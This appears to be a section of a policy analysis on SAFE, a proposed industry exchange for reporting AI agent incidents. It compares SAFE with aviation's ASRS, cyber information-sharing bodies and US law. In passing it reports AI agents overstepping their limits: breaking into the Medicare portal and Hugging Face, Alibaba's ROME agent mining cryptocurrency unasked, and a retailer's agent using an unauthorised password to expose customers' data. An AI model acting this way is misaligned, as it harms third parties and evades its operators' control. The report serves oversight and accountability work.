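SAFE depends on companies sending it honest accounts of their own failures, but these accounts can expose them to lawsuits and lose them customers. Pilots can similarly lose their licences for admitting mistakes made in flight. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the NASA scheme that SAFE takes as its model, has nonetheless got them to report. It has received more than a million reports, according to TinyFish.

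### Why pilots report

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone operators can all file reports with ASRS voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to run a similar scheme itself. It failed after about a year, probably because the agency asking people to admit mistakes was also the one that punished them. In 1976 the FAA made an agreement with NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, and NASA has run the system ever since.

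NASA's staff first screen each report for crimes and accidents. Under the current FAA circular, they refer crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. They then remove the reporter's identity. The reporter's name is on a strip, which NASA sends back as proof of filing and does not copy. An older version of the circular, the FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D*, gives 72 hours as the normal time for removing the identity, unless NASA needs to ask the reporter something. A later version, the FAA's *AC 00-46E*, reports no breach of confidentiality in more than 34 years.

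Filing also brings a reward. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* sets out for drone operators:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years.
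- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The offer would be much less attractive if the FAA could use the report to prove the violation. A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, therefore bars the agency from using ASRS reports in disciplinary action. The FAA can still act on other evidence, such as a radar recording, but a pilot who filed in time keeps the waiver.

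The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA asks people not to send it reports about either, because it forwards those reports to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

The system is meant for cases like Gabriel Accascina's flight through controlled airspace. As he explains in CircleID, another radio call drowned out the words that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear". He had made an honest mistake, hurt nobody and reported it promptly, so he received limited immunity. His report was useful because other pilots could mishear the same kind of message in busier airspace.

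### SAFE compared with ASRS

| Reason to stay silent | How ASRS deals with it | SAFE as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| The body reading the report could punish the reporter | NASA receives it, not the FAA | An industry-run body would receive it, with governments as observers |
| The reporter's name could get out | NASA removes the name, normally within 72 hours | Removing identities is a principle, without a working procedure |
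| A regulator could use the admission | The FAA cannot use the report and waives penalties for honest mistakes | Regulators keep their powers, and no safe harbor exists |
| An injured party could sue | The FAA's waiver does not cover private lawsuits | Affected organisations keep their right to sue |
| Nothing would come of reporting | NASA publishes a database and safety bulletins | SAFE would publish recommendations, tests and other defences |

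SAFE does fairly well on the first and last rows. Its analysts could not fine anyone, although some might work for the reporting company's competitors.

SAFE would find it harder than NASA does to remove the identity of whoever sent a report. NASA can delete a pilot's name within days because it rarely needs to speak to the pilot again. SAFE would expect a repair update 90 days after an incident, so somebody there would have to know which company sent the report at least until then. During that time a hacker could steal the company's name, or a court could order SAFE to reveal it. SAFE could reduce the risk by having a separate office hold the names, so that the analysts saw only case numbers.

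Another difference is who does the reporting. A pilot can file a report without asking the airline. A company's report would pass through engineers, managers and lawyers, any of whom might soften or stop it. None of the published accounts of the draft describes a way for an employee to report without the employer's approval. Aviation accepts reports from both individuals and organisations. The FAA's circular allows organisations to send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers. SAFE could accept reports from individuals too, though many AI employees have signed confidentiality agreements that would make this risky for them.

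Giving SAFE's members the FAA's waiver unchanged would not work well either. A pilot can reasonably hope to go five years without a violation, but a company running thousands of agents could lose its protection after one bad week. An AI version would also have to define "accident". If it excluded every break-in that exposed data, it would cover little besides near misses.

The ten-day condition would be more useful. The period can start when a person should have known about a violation, so a pilot gains nothing by choosing not to find out. To meet this condition, OpenAI would also have had to report sooner after its agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal. Counted from when the company's security team documented the breach, the ten days would have run out on 22 August 2026 at the latest, almost three weeks before OpenAI told the agency.

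### A company's choice

In the earlier example, an online retailer's agent logged in to a delivery firm's database and exposed the names and addresses of 800 people. If the retailer warned the delivery firm quickly, the firm could cancel the stolen password before a criminal used it, which could limit the damages the retailer might have to pay. Customers may forgive a company that admits its mistake. SAFE's analysts might also recognise the problem and tell the retailer which setting to change.

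On the other side, the delivery firm could sue or end its contract, a data-protection authority could investigate, and some customers would leave.

The retailer could get several of the benefits without reporting to SAFE. It could warn the delivery firm by phone and read SAFE's published advice for free. Pilots can also read NASA's bulletins without filing a report, but only those who file one get the waiver. SAFE offers companies no comparable reward for reporting. It could offer free help with investigations, or warn members a few days before everyone else. A longer head start would undermine Accascina's case for making the lessons public.

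The retailer's incentive to report depends heavily on the chance of discovery. Suppose, using invented figures, that reporting the incident would cost the retailer $2 million, and that it would cost $5 million if somebody else exposed it later, because courts and customers are harder on a cover-up. The expected cost of staying silent is then $5 million multiplied by the chance of exposure. That equals the cost of reporting if the chance is 40%, but at 10% it falls to $500,000, a quarter of the cost of reporting.

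With a 10% chance of discovery, reporting the incident would break even with covering it up if a safe harbor cut the cost of reporting to $500,000, or if the cost of an exposed cover-up rose to $20 million. It would also break even if the chance of discovery rose to 40%. These estimates leave out the value of SAFE's advice, the consciences of the people involved, and any legal duty the retailer may have to notify someone.

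If the delivery firm's system had rejected the password, the incident would have been a near miss. Outsiders would probably not have heard about it, but there would also have been almost nothing to sue over. Reporting it would mainly have taken a few days of staff time and risked embarrassment if the report leaked. A modest reward and reliable confidentiality might be enough to persuade firms to report near misses.

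Confidentiality would protect the retailer much less after a successful break-in. The retailer would have to warn the delivery firm first, so the firm, which would have the best reason to sue, would usually know about the incident before the exchange did.

### Keeping evidence and sending it to SAFE

The retailer would also have to preserve its prompts, logs and other records. In a US lawsuit, the delivery firm could demand them during discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. TinyFish quotes the draft as providing that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", and argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could therefore also obtain records kept to help the industry learn.

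SAFE would be responsible for only part of this exposure. American courts already expect a company to keep relevant records once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and they can penalise one that destroys them. A company whose agent has broken into somebody else's database can usually foresee a lawsuit immediately. SAFE's preservation rule would make more difference after a near miss, when the company could otherwise have deleted its logs on the normal schedule. The rule would also give opposing lawyers a list of nine kinds of evidence to request.

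Good records can help the company too. If the delivery firm claimed that the agent had copied 8,000 addresses, the retailer could use its logs to show that the agent had copied only 800. The bigger worry is that a company that expects its logs to end up in court has a reason to record less, and the draft, as reported, wouldn't stop it.

Sending a report creates a separate legal exposure because it produces a new document. The retailer would write it within days of the incident, before it fully understood what went wrong, and a lawyer could later compare it with a corrected account. A court could order either the retailer or SAFE to hand over the report, even if SAFE's staff and members had agreed to keep it confidential.

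The report could also weaken legal privilege, the rule that lets a company withhold confidential discussions with its lawyers, and work prepared for a lawsuit, from the other side. Sharing such material with outsiders can forfeit the protection. After a 2019 breach affecting about 100 million Americans, lawyers for Capital One, a bank that now belongs to the alliance, commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a court ordered the bank to give that report to the customers suing it, mainly because the bank would have wanted a similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with dozens of employees, four regulators and its accountants.

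A careful retailer would therefore send SAFE the facts and keep its lawyers' views on blame to itself. This should usually work, since SAFE's analysts need to know which safeguard failed, not whether a court would call the failure negligent. But some facts are damaging in themselves. For example, a retailer's admission that it had switched off the alert would be even more useful to the delivery firm's lawyer than to SAFE's analysts.

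The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 separates the two kinds of exposure fairly neatly for American hospitals. A hospital can send analyses of its mistakes to a specialised safety organisation, and those analyses are generally privileged. The patient's original medical records are not, so an injured patient can still use them in court. A similar law for SAFE would protect the report but leave the logs open to discovery.

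### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the existing US law closest to what SAFE needs. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), the act protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators of a cyber threat with the federal government or with each other.

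The liability protection covers only the act of sharing. If the maker of the retailer's harness sued because a report to SAFE revealed a weakness in its product, the Act might defeat the claim. But the retailer has more reason to fear a lawsuit from the delivery firm over the break-in, which the Act would not prevent.

The antitrust protection matters because SAFE would bring competitors together to discuss their suppliers' failures. The Act lets companies exchange threat information for security purposes without breaking antitrust law, but it does not let them organise a boycott. For example, members could tell one another that a harness saved tokens by default, but the Act would not protect them if they agreed not to buy it.

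Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* also lists exemptions from freedom-of-information requests and safeguards against losing legal privilege. Those provisions apply to information that companies give to the government, so they would do little to protect a report sent only to SAFE.

All the protections depend on following the Act's rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). One rule requires a company to remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. This is easy for a list of hostile internet addresses but harder for an agent's records, which may contain thousands of customers' messages.

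#### Whether the Act is in force

The Act was in force in early December 2026 under a temporary extension to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). It had first expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress renewed it six weeks later, on 12 November, until 30 January 2026. It then lapsed again for several days before Congress extended it to the end of September.

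Congress does not appear to have agreed to renew the law beyond that date. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill. Only the House version included one. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the relevant Senate committee, wants any long renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech.

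Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations new to sharing. This matters more for SAFE than for established groups, because all its members would be new to SAFE and many would be deciding whether to take part.

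#### Whether it covers a report about one's own agent

The Act protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", which the U.S. Code's *§ 650. Definitions* (2024) defines broadly. An indicator is information necessary to describe or identify things such as a vulnerability, a way of defeating a security control, or the harm an incident caused. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security of a system or its data.

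Neither definition requires a human attacker or an outsider. The retailer's agent used a password that nobody had authorised it to use, which fits the wording reasonably well, and the retailer's description of how the agent got in would probably count as an indicator. The definition of a vulnerability includes weaknesses in a "process, or procedure" as well as in hardware and software, so it could also cover a company's habit of leaving passwords in shared documents.

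The Act's definitions fit other parts of a SAFE report less well. An indicator has to be *necessary* to describe the threat or vulnerability. The password and the agent's commands should pass that test, but the full record of who approved the project and every prompt from the previous month might not. If a customer-service agent with legitimate access mistakenly showed one client's details to another, it is also debatable whether anyone made an "unauthorized effort". The Act also excludes actions that only break consumer terms of service, which could exclude a case in which an agent only opened fake accounts.

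The defences that SAFE is meant to publish are easier to classify. A defensive measure can be a procedure, signature or technique that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat or vulnerability, which clearly covers detection rules and recommended token settings.

Daniel told Roll Call he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires. He also wants Congress to update them, for example to mention distillation attacks, in which somebody trains a model on a rival's outputs. His reading seems right, but a good argument may not satisfy a company's lawyers when the company's own agent has caused an accident. A short amendment naming incidents caused by AI agents would remove most of the doubt.

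### Culture or immunity

Nvidia responds to these worries by saying that security companies already share information and will continue to do so. Julien Soriano, its deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that the proposal had met "very little pushback" and that the companies he had heard from "want to share."

The culture Soriano describes is real, and its members kept sharing information through two lapses of the 2015 Act. But they mostly share information about attackers. A company looks vigilant when it passes on a criminal's internet address, but careless when it reports a break-in by its own agent. Soriano was also speaking in the week the draft came out, probably mostly to people from companies that had just joined the alliance. They had little reason to object to a draft that did not yet bind them.

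OpenAI's and Anthropic's conduct is better evidence for his view. Both companies published embarrassing accounts of their models' behaviour without any safe harbor. However, OpenAI did so after Hugging Face had already made the break-in public, and Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's announcement. As the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* notes, OpenAI did not report a less publicised incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason, and argues for stronger incentives to report voluntarily.

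Immunity would be such an incentive, but Justin Philip Flores, commenting on Accascina's article, thinks it would be "a hard sell" to lawmakers and voters after so many failures of containment. He has a strong case. The FAA's waiver of a pilot's fine protects one person's livelihood, takes no compensation from victims and does not apply to accidents. Full immunity for the retailer would leave the delivery firm and 800 customers to pay for someone else's mistake. Immunity would also benefit some of the richest companies in the world.

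*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds that few schemes both learn from failures and hold companies responsible for them, because people stop volunteering information to a body that may fine them. It suggests separate systems for the two purposes. Under that approach, SAFE reports could have a limited protection. Regulators and courts could not use a report against the company that filed it, but could use any other evidence, and injured parties would keep their right to sue and to demand the logs. Congress might accept this rule more readily than immunity, although on the figures in the retailer's case it would remove only a small part of the cost of reporting honestly.

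### Who would find out anyway

Flores's other objection, that nobody watches AI agents the way air traffic controllers watch aircraft, also affects how much a safe harbor is worth. A pilot who suspects that radar has recorded a mistake has a strong reason to file within ten days and get the FAA's waiver. A company that doubts anyone will notice its agent's mistake gains much less from a promise of leniency. In the retailer's case, if the chance of exposure were only 2%, silence would cost $100,000 on average, so reporting would still be more expensive even if a safe harbor cut its cost to $500,000.

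The known cases suggest that outsiders often do not notice:

| Incident | Who noticed first | Who made it public first |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's ROME agent | Alibaba's cloud firewall | Alibaba's researchers |
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which did not know whose agent it was |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Anthropic, in old test records | Anthropic |
| The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) test | AISI's network monitoring | AISI |
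| The Medicare portal | OpenAI, in old test records | The Australian government, after OpenAI told it |

Hugging Face is the only outside victim in the table that noticed an incident first, and the main exception to Flores's claim that the public "knew nothing until the providers chose to say". In AISI's case, somebody publicly challenged the agent's malicious code, but the people involved do not seem to have known that it came from a government test. The table can only include incidents that somebody both noticed and disclosed, so it inevitably makes everyone look a little better than they should.

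ROME is a useful case because even its developers were slow to understand what it had done. Alibaba's researchers reported that the agent had opened a connection to an outside computer and used the company's hardware to mine cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. According to Flores's summary, the team training the agent discovered this only after matching the times of the firewall's alerts with records of the agent's activity.

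Alibaba disclosed the incident briefly in a long technical paper, and Flores says the press did not pick it up for months. Hardly anybody who could have used the information knew about it. An exchange with staff who read reports as they arrived would have been an improvement. But SAFE's main rules might not have required a report, because the agent seems to have misused Alibaba's own machines and not a third party's. In that case, Alibaba could only have reported it as a near miss.

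The firewall worked a little like radar, but gave a much less complete picture. A cloud company or website owner that sees unusual traffic usually can't tell whether a person, an ordinary program or an AI agent is responsible, let alone whose agent it is.

By combining reports from several observers, the FAA's reporting systems captured an estimated 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, according to a study cited in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total. SAFE should not be expected to get near 91%, because people have little reason to hide a bird strike and it often leaves visible damage.

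SAFE could still borrow the method by taking reports from hosting companies and victims and checking them against operators' logs. If agents also carried a signed identifier when they connected to other people's systems, a victim would know whom to contact. An agent that had escaped its controls might not use the identifier, but some accidents would become traceable, and a company deciding whether to stay silent would have to consider the chance of being identified.

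## How SAFE compares with cybersecurity's information-sharing bodies

Security companies already share information, as Nvidia says, and some of the bodies they use are more than 20 years old. The bodies' rules on joining, contributing and secrecy vary widely. Most collect information about outside attackers or flawed software, not accounts of their members' own failures.

### Sector centres

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a hub where the owners and operators of important services share security data, usually within one sector. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) gives water, finance and healthcare as examples of these sectors. The financial sector's centre, FS-ISAC, opened in 1999, a year after a presidential directive encouraged industries to set up ISACs. It is a non-profit that banks, insurers and other financial firms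 pay to join.

A bank that finds a fake copy of its staff login page can send FS-ISAC the page's address and the email that led employees there, under its own name or anonymously. The centre's analysts check the report, add what they know about the attacker and warn the other members, who can block the address. The warning carries a colour from the Traffic Light Protocol, a common set of labels for how far recipients may share information. Recipients may not pass on a red warning. They may share an amber one within their organisations and with clients who need it, a green one with the wider security community, and a clear one with anyone. SAFE could adopt these labels as they are.

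Sharing through FS-ISAC is voluntary, so a bank can read other members' warnings without sending any of its own. FS-ISAC works partly because its members face the same criminals. SAFE's members would have less in common, since a model developer, a delivery firm and a hospital may run very different agents.

Companies are still forming new information-sharing bodies. In May 2026, eight American telecom companies, including AT&T, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon, founded their own centre, C2 ISAC (McCann, 2026, *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*). C2 ISAC's leaders think some joint projects will be easier to coordinate in private than in government-led structures (TeleInfoToday, 2026). They have not settled how to admit more companies.

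### The Cyber Threat Alliance

The Cyber Threat Alliance, Michael Daniel's group, requires its members to share information. Most of them are competing security companies. Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks started the group informally in 2014, and it became an independent non-profit in 2017 with Check Point, Cisco, McAfee and Symantec as the other founding members. Four of those six companies now belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, so some of SAFE's likely members have years of experience with compulsory sharing.

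At first, each member had to supply 1,000 new malicious programs a day that were not already available through a public scanning service. That quota rewarded volume, and the group later moved to a points system that also credits context, such as the stage of an attack at which criminals use a file. Members must share a minimum amount. They also show one another research before publishing it, so that every member's products can block a new threat on the day it becomes public.

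The requirement suits security companies because they find new malware every day. They can also share what they find without losing much business, since customers choose between them largely on what their products do with the data. An ordinary business running a few agents, however, might go a year without an incident worth reporting.

### The US government's two programmes

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, started Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) in 2016 as a free service that passes warnings between computers in close to real time. A participant submits an indicator, such as the address of the fake login page, in a standard format, and CISA distributes it to other participants, which include federal agencies, companies, ISACs and foreign governments. CISA needs a company's consent before identifying it to other federal bodies.

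Staff from agencies and companies do most of the sharing in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), which CISA set up in 2021. They compare what they are seeing, plan for emergencies and write public advisories together. Staff used the JCDC to exchange findings while attackers were exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software. In January 2025, CISA released a JCDC playbook with voluntary procedures for sharing information about the security of AI systems (CISA, 2025). Of the older arrangements, the JCDC comes closest to SAFE's subject, but it does not require anyone to report.

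Neither programme has a settled future. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CISA is rebuilding after staffing cuts and plans to spend a year reviewing what it can do. The White House has also set up an AI task force, and Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found CISA missing from the public discussion of it. Experts told Geller that without CISA, the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators. Staffing cuts probably hurt JCDC more than an automated service, because JCDC depends on experienced staff and personal contacts.

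### Akrites

Akrites is the newest of the existing bodies. The Linux Foundation (2026), which also hosts SAFE, launched it on 25 June 2026 to handle flaws in important open-source software. Its founders argue in their open letter, *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, that AI now takes minutes to find a serious flaw that used to take an expert weeks. The volunteers who maintain much of this software cannot keep up with the reports.

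If five companies scanned the same software library with AI and described the same memory error in five different ways, Akrites' response team would merge the reports, confirm the flaw, prepare a fix with the library's maintainers and coordinate the announcement. Francis Perron, who directs the team, wrote on a public security mailing list that it will normally have a patch ready before it discloses anything (Perron, 2026). He was responding to a concern that Akrites would duplicate an existing private list that gives Linux distributors early access to fixes, and said that Akrites would use established channels for that step.

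According to a rumour on the same mailing list, Akrites would take over projects that fixed their software too slowly. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but not on Akrites, pointed out that Akrites would become the maintainer only of packages that have no active maintainer.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are founding members of Akrites, as are Cisco, Nvidia and Red Hat, three of SAFE's named drafters. The three AI developers therefore do not object to confidential sharing run by the Linux Foundation, or to participating alongside Nvidia. But their membership does not show that they would report their own mistakes, because a flaw in an open-source library is usually someone else's mistake or no one's in particular.

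Organisations join Akrites by contributing engineers or money. This requirement makes sense because people who can write fixes are its scarcest resource. Endor Labs, a founding member, said at the launch that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed open-source flaws found in recent months. JPMorganChase, another founder, wants to judge the effort by how many systems are patched rather than how many patches are released. SAFE could similarly judge its recommendations by how many systems adopt them.

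Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that Akrites' secrecy makes sense. He argues that if AI can find a flaw, attackers can too, and that keeping it confidential may only slow the fix. October's attacks on PHP, which began before the patches came out, give his argument some support. The argument applies less to SAFE, because an outsider with a good model can rediscover a flaw in public code but can't reconstruct a company's internal account of what its agent did.

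*Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026) reported in August that Akrites would begin accepting reports in September. Akrites has at most about three months of experience, which is too little to show whether the model works.

### The arrangements side by side

| | FS-ISAC | Cyber Threat Alliance | AIS | JCDC | Akrites | SAFE as drafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members share | Warnings, signs of attack and advice | Signs of attack with context, and early research | Machine-readable signs of attack and defences | Findings, plans and advisories | Flaws in open-source software, and fixes | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents |
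| Who may join | Financial firms | Mainly security companies | Companies, governments and ISACs | Partner companies and agencies | Organisations that give engineers or money | AI developers, users, suppliers and researchers, with governments as observers |
| Required contribution | None beyond fees | A minimum level of sharing | None | None | Engineers or money | A report after each qualifying event |
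| Who holds the data | FS-ISAC | The group's own platform | CISA | CISA and the partners involved | The shared response team | Undecided |
| Speed | Minutes to days | Largely automated | Close to real time | Depends on the emergency | Depends on when a fix is ready | A warning as soon as possible and a report in four business days |
| What becomes public | Selected advice | Members' own research | Little; even the "public" collection requires signed terms | Joint advisories and playbooks | The flaw and its fix | Lessons, tests and other defences |
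| Legal protection | The 2015 Act | The 2015 Act | The 2015 Act, including the extra protections for information given to government | The 2015 Act, for information that qualifies | The 2015 Act, probably, for details of flaws | The 2015 Act for some of a report, and no safe harbor |

SAFE would be slower than AIS, but the two serve different purposes. A fake login page may be online for only a few hours, so a warning about it loses most of its value within a day. The lesson that agents shouldn't keep permanent tokens will still be useful next year. Only SAFE's direct warnings to affected organisations need AIS's speed, and those would not pass through the exchange.

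Most of the protection in the last row depends on the 2015 Act, which will lapse again on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

### What the audits of AIS found

The Act required inspectors general to review federal threat sharing every two years, so AIS has a better public record than the private bodies. DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), from the watchdog of the department that CISA belongs to, includes these figures:

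| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in AIS fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The number of items shared collapsed in 2022 and then recovered, and a handful of contributors caused both changes. One federal body had been supplying about nine million items, and the total fell by roughly that much when it stopped. In March 2024 a private security platform joined and added more than four million items to each of two collections, which made up 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one. All the other participants together shared fewer than 2.3 million items that year. If the platform leaves, AIS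 could shrink as suddenly as it did in 2022.

In a 2024 report, the watchdog blamed weak outreach for part of the decline, according to FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says*. An audit, DHS OIG (2020), had already urged CISA to finish upgrading the system, hire staff for training and outreach, and get participants to share more.

AIS's volume more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, but Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* reports that the audit of those two years found the information "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". The main complaint was missing context. A bank that receives an internet address with no explanation cannot tell whether it belongs to a criminal's server, a hacked school website or a large hosting company that thousands of honest customers use.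 The bank then has to either ignore the warning, which makes it useless, or block the address and risk cutting off its own customers.

The 2025 report is slightly more favorable to AIS. The private participants whom the auditors interviewed called it useful and effective. However, the auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal. Participants who never look at AIS are unlikely to answer questions about it, so the replies probably make it seem more useful than it is.

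CISA put the average cost of running AIS at about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. A single warning that stopped a serious attack on a hospital could justify much of that spending, but counts of participants and indicators cannot show whether any warning stopped one.

These figures stop at the end of 2024. Since then the 2015 Act has lapsed twice, and CISA has planned to merge AIS into a newer platform, Threat Intelligence Enterprise Services, that would also carry commercial data. In September 2025 the agency said it had no near-term plan to close AIS and would finish weighing its costs and benefits by the end of June 2026. A wider review that CISA announced in October could change that plan.

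### What studies of threat feeds found

Researchers have examined more directly the quality of threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of suspicious addresses, websites or files. In 2019, Vector Guo Li and colleagues compared 47 lists of internet addresses and eight lists of malicious files from public and commercial sources. They found little overlap, even between lists that claimed to cover the same kind of threat.

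Expensive feeds also overlapped very little. In 2020 Xander Bouwman and colleagues at Delft University of Technology compared two leading commercial vendors. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors said they were tracking, their indicators overlapped by only 2.5% to 4% on average. When an indicator appeared in both feeds, one vendor listed it about a month after the other on average.

Also in 2020, Harm Griffioen, Tim Booij and Christian Doerr studied free feeds over more than a year. Most of the indicators had been active for at least 20 days before they appeared on a list. The researchers also found that blocking every listed address could block many innocent websites, because these often share an address with a malicious one.

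Low overlap between vendors' data can support more sharing, because pooling the data should help everyone if each vendor sees a different part of the threat. But it can also count against sharing, because it suggests that most of the threat is missing from every vendor's data and that even a large pool would miss a lot. Some of the mismatch may only reflect differences in how vendors define an attacker group.

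Bouwman's team also interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence. They worried less about gaps in coverage than the researchers had expected, and mostly wanted material that saved their analysts time. SAFE could probably satisfy such readers with ten well-explained findings a year rather than thousands.

A 2022 study by Bouwman and colleagues examined a very large sharing group, the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. More than 4,000 volunteers joined it to block websites exploiting the pandemic, but the group mostly collected information that the security industry already had. Its automatic quality checks rejected many of the volunteers' own finds, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of the websites on its blocklist were related to COVID-19.

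Existing services had already identified 58.4% of all the websites on the list when the coalition added them, but only 25.1% of the small share related to COVID-19. The list was therefore most valuable where the coalition kept to its original subject. This is a reason for SAFE to leave ordinary malware to the ISACs and concentrate on agents' failures, which the older bodies do not collect systematically.

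All four studies predate the agent incidents of 2026. Agents can set up new accounts and servers quickly, so lists of addresses probably go out of date even faster now. The studies also measured lists of indicators, not detailed accounts of incidents, so they cannot show how well SAFE's reports would work. They are better evidence of what SAFE should avoid copying.

### Making members contribute

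Letting everyone read SAFE's lessons for free would be harmless as long as enough organisations still reported incidents. That may not happen if reporting is voluntary. Participants in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) did not have to share anything, and its volume came to depend on one or two large contributors.

The draft's duty to report is stricter than an ISAC's rules and closer to those of the Cyber Threat Alliance. But SAFE couldn't simply copy the Cyber Threat Alliance's minimum sharing requirement. A quota of, say, four reports a year would penalize members whose agents had few incidents, and members who were short of the quota could meet it by reporting trivial accidents.

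A rule triggered by incidents has a different weakness. If a bank files nothing for a year, SAFE cannot tell whether the bank's agents caused no incidents, its staff missed them or its lawyers blocked the reports. Twice a year, SAFE could ask every member for a short statement of how many agent sessions it recorded, how it searched them and how many reportable events it found. A senior executive would sign the statement. Reporting no events would then also count as a contribution, and a false statement would be much more embarrassing than filing nothing. Members without incidents could also lend engineers to test SAFE's recommendations, as Akrites' members do to test fixes.

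Requiring reports would not stop SAFE from depending on a few sources, another of AIS's problems. A heavy user of agents with good monitoring, such as Uber, might send more reports than 50 smaller members together. SAFE's findings would then mostly describe one company's agents. SAFE could at least publish how many organisations' reports support each finding.

SAFE could also estimate how many incidents it was missing, but only if it accepted reports from outsiders, such as victims and hosting companies, as well as from operators. Suppose that operators report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 30, and six incidents appear in both groups. If the two groups notice incidents independently, the outsiders' 30 reports are a fair sample of all incidents, and operators reported six of them, or 20%. The operators' 40 reports would then be about 20% of a total of roughly 200 incidents. SAFE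 would know about 64 of these and be missing about 136. The true total would probably be higher, because both groups are more likely to notice dramatic incidents, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake.

### Context and trust

Unlike AIS's indicators, SAFE's reports would include plenty of context. With prompts, tool calls, permissions and a timeline, they might well contain too much for anyone to read quickly. But the published versions have to keep the context that readers need. "Agents misused stored tokens" would be nearly as useless to a small business as a bare internet address. The business needs to know which setting to change, which kinds of agent the advice applies to and how to check that the change worked.

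Trust is harder to keep as a group grows. If each member of an exchange had a 1% chance of leaking a confidential report in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 8% with eight members, as in C2 ISAC, and about 70% with 120. Real organisations vary in how careful they are, but a large exchange clearly can't give every member every report.

A large membership also has benefits, since eight telecom companies could not see a pattern that spans six industries. SAFE could get most of the benefit without the leaks if a small permanent staff read the raw reports and members saw only the findings. When the staff needed outside help, they could call in a few experts who did not compete with the company concerned. The Traffic Light Protocol would cover material that had to be shared more widely.

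### The AI-ISAC

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Department of Homeland Security create and run an ISAC for AI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The ISAC would share information about threats to AI security across critical infrastructure, but it doesn't appear to exist yet.

The AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) would be the first such centre for a technology instead of a sector. Cybersecurity Dive expected it to cover dangers such as sophisticated phishing, autonomous malware and vulnerabilities in AI models. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a "pre-decisional memo" was still moving through the government and that he knew of no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW. Nobody seems to have announced a launch since.

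*Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the technology industry's IT-ISAC, argues for using the existing bodies. This is reasonable for many threats. When criminals use AI to write better phishing emails to banks, for example, FS-ISAC already has the right members and knows how banks work. The case for a new centre is stronger when a model used by banks, hospitals and power companies has a weakness, because each sector's ISAC might see only one or two cases.

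Andersen also said the government wanted to get the AI-ISAC right so that industry would not feel the need for "a separate, parallel group". Six months later, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE, which could become such a group.

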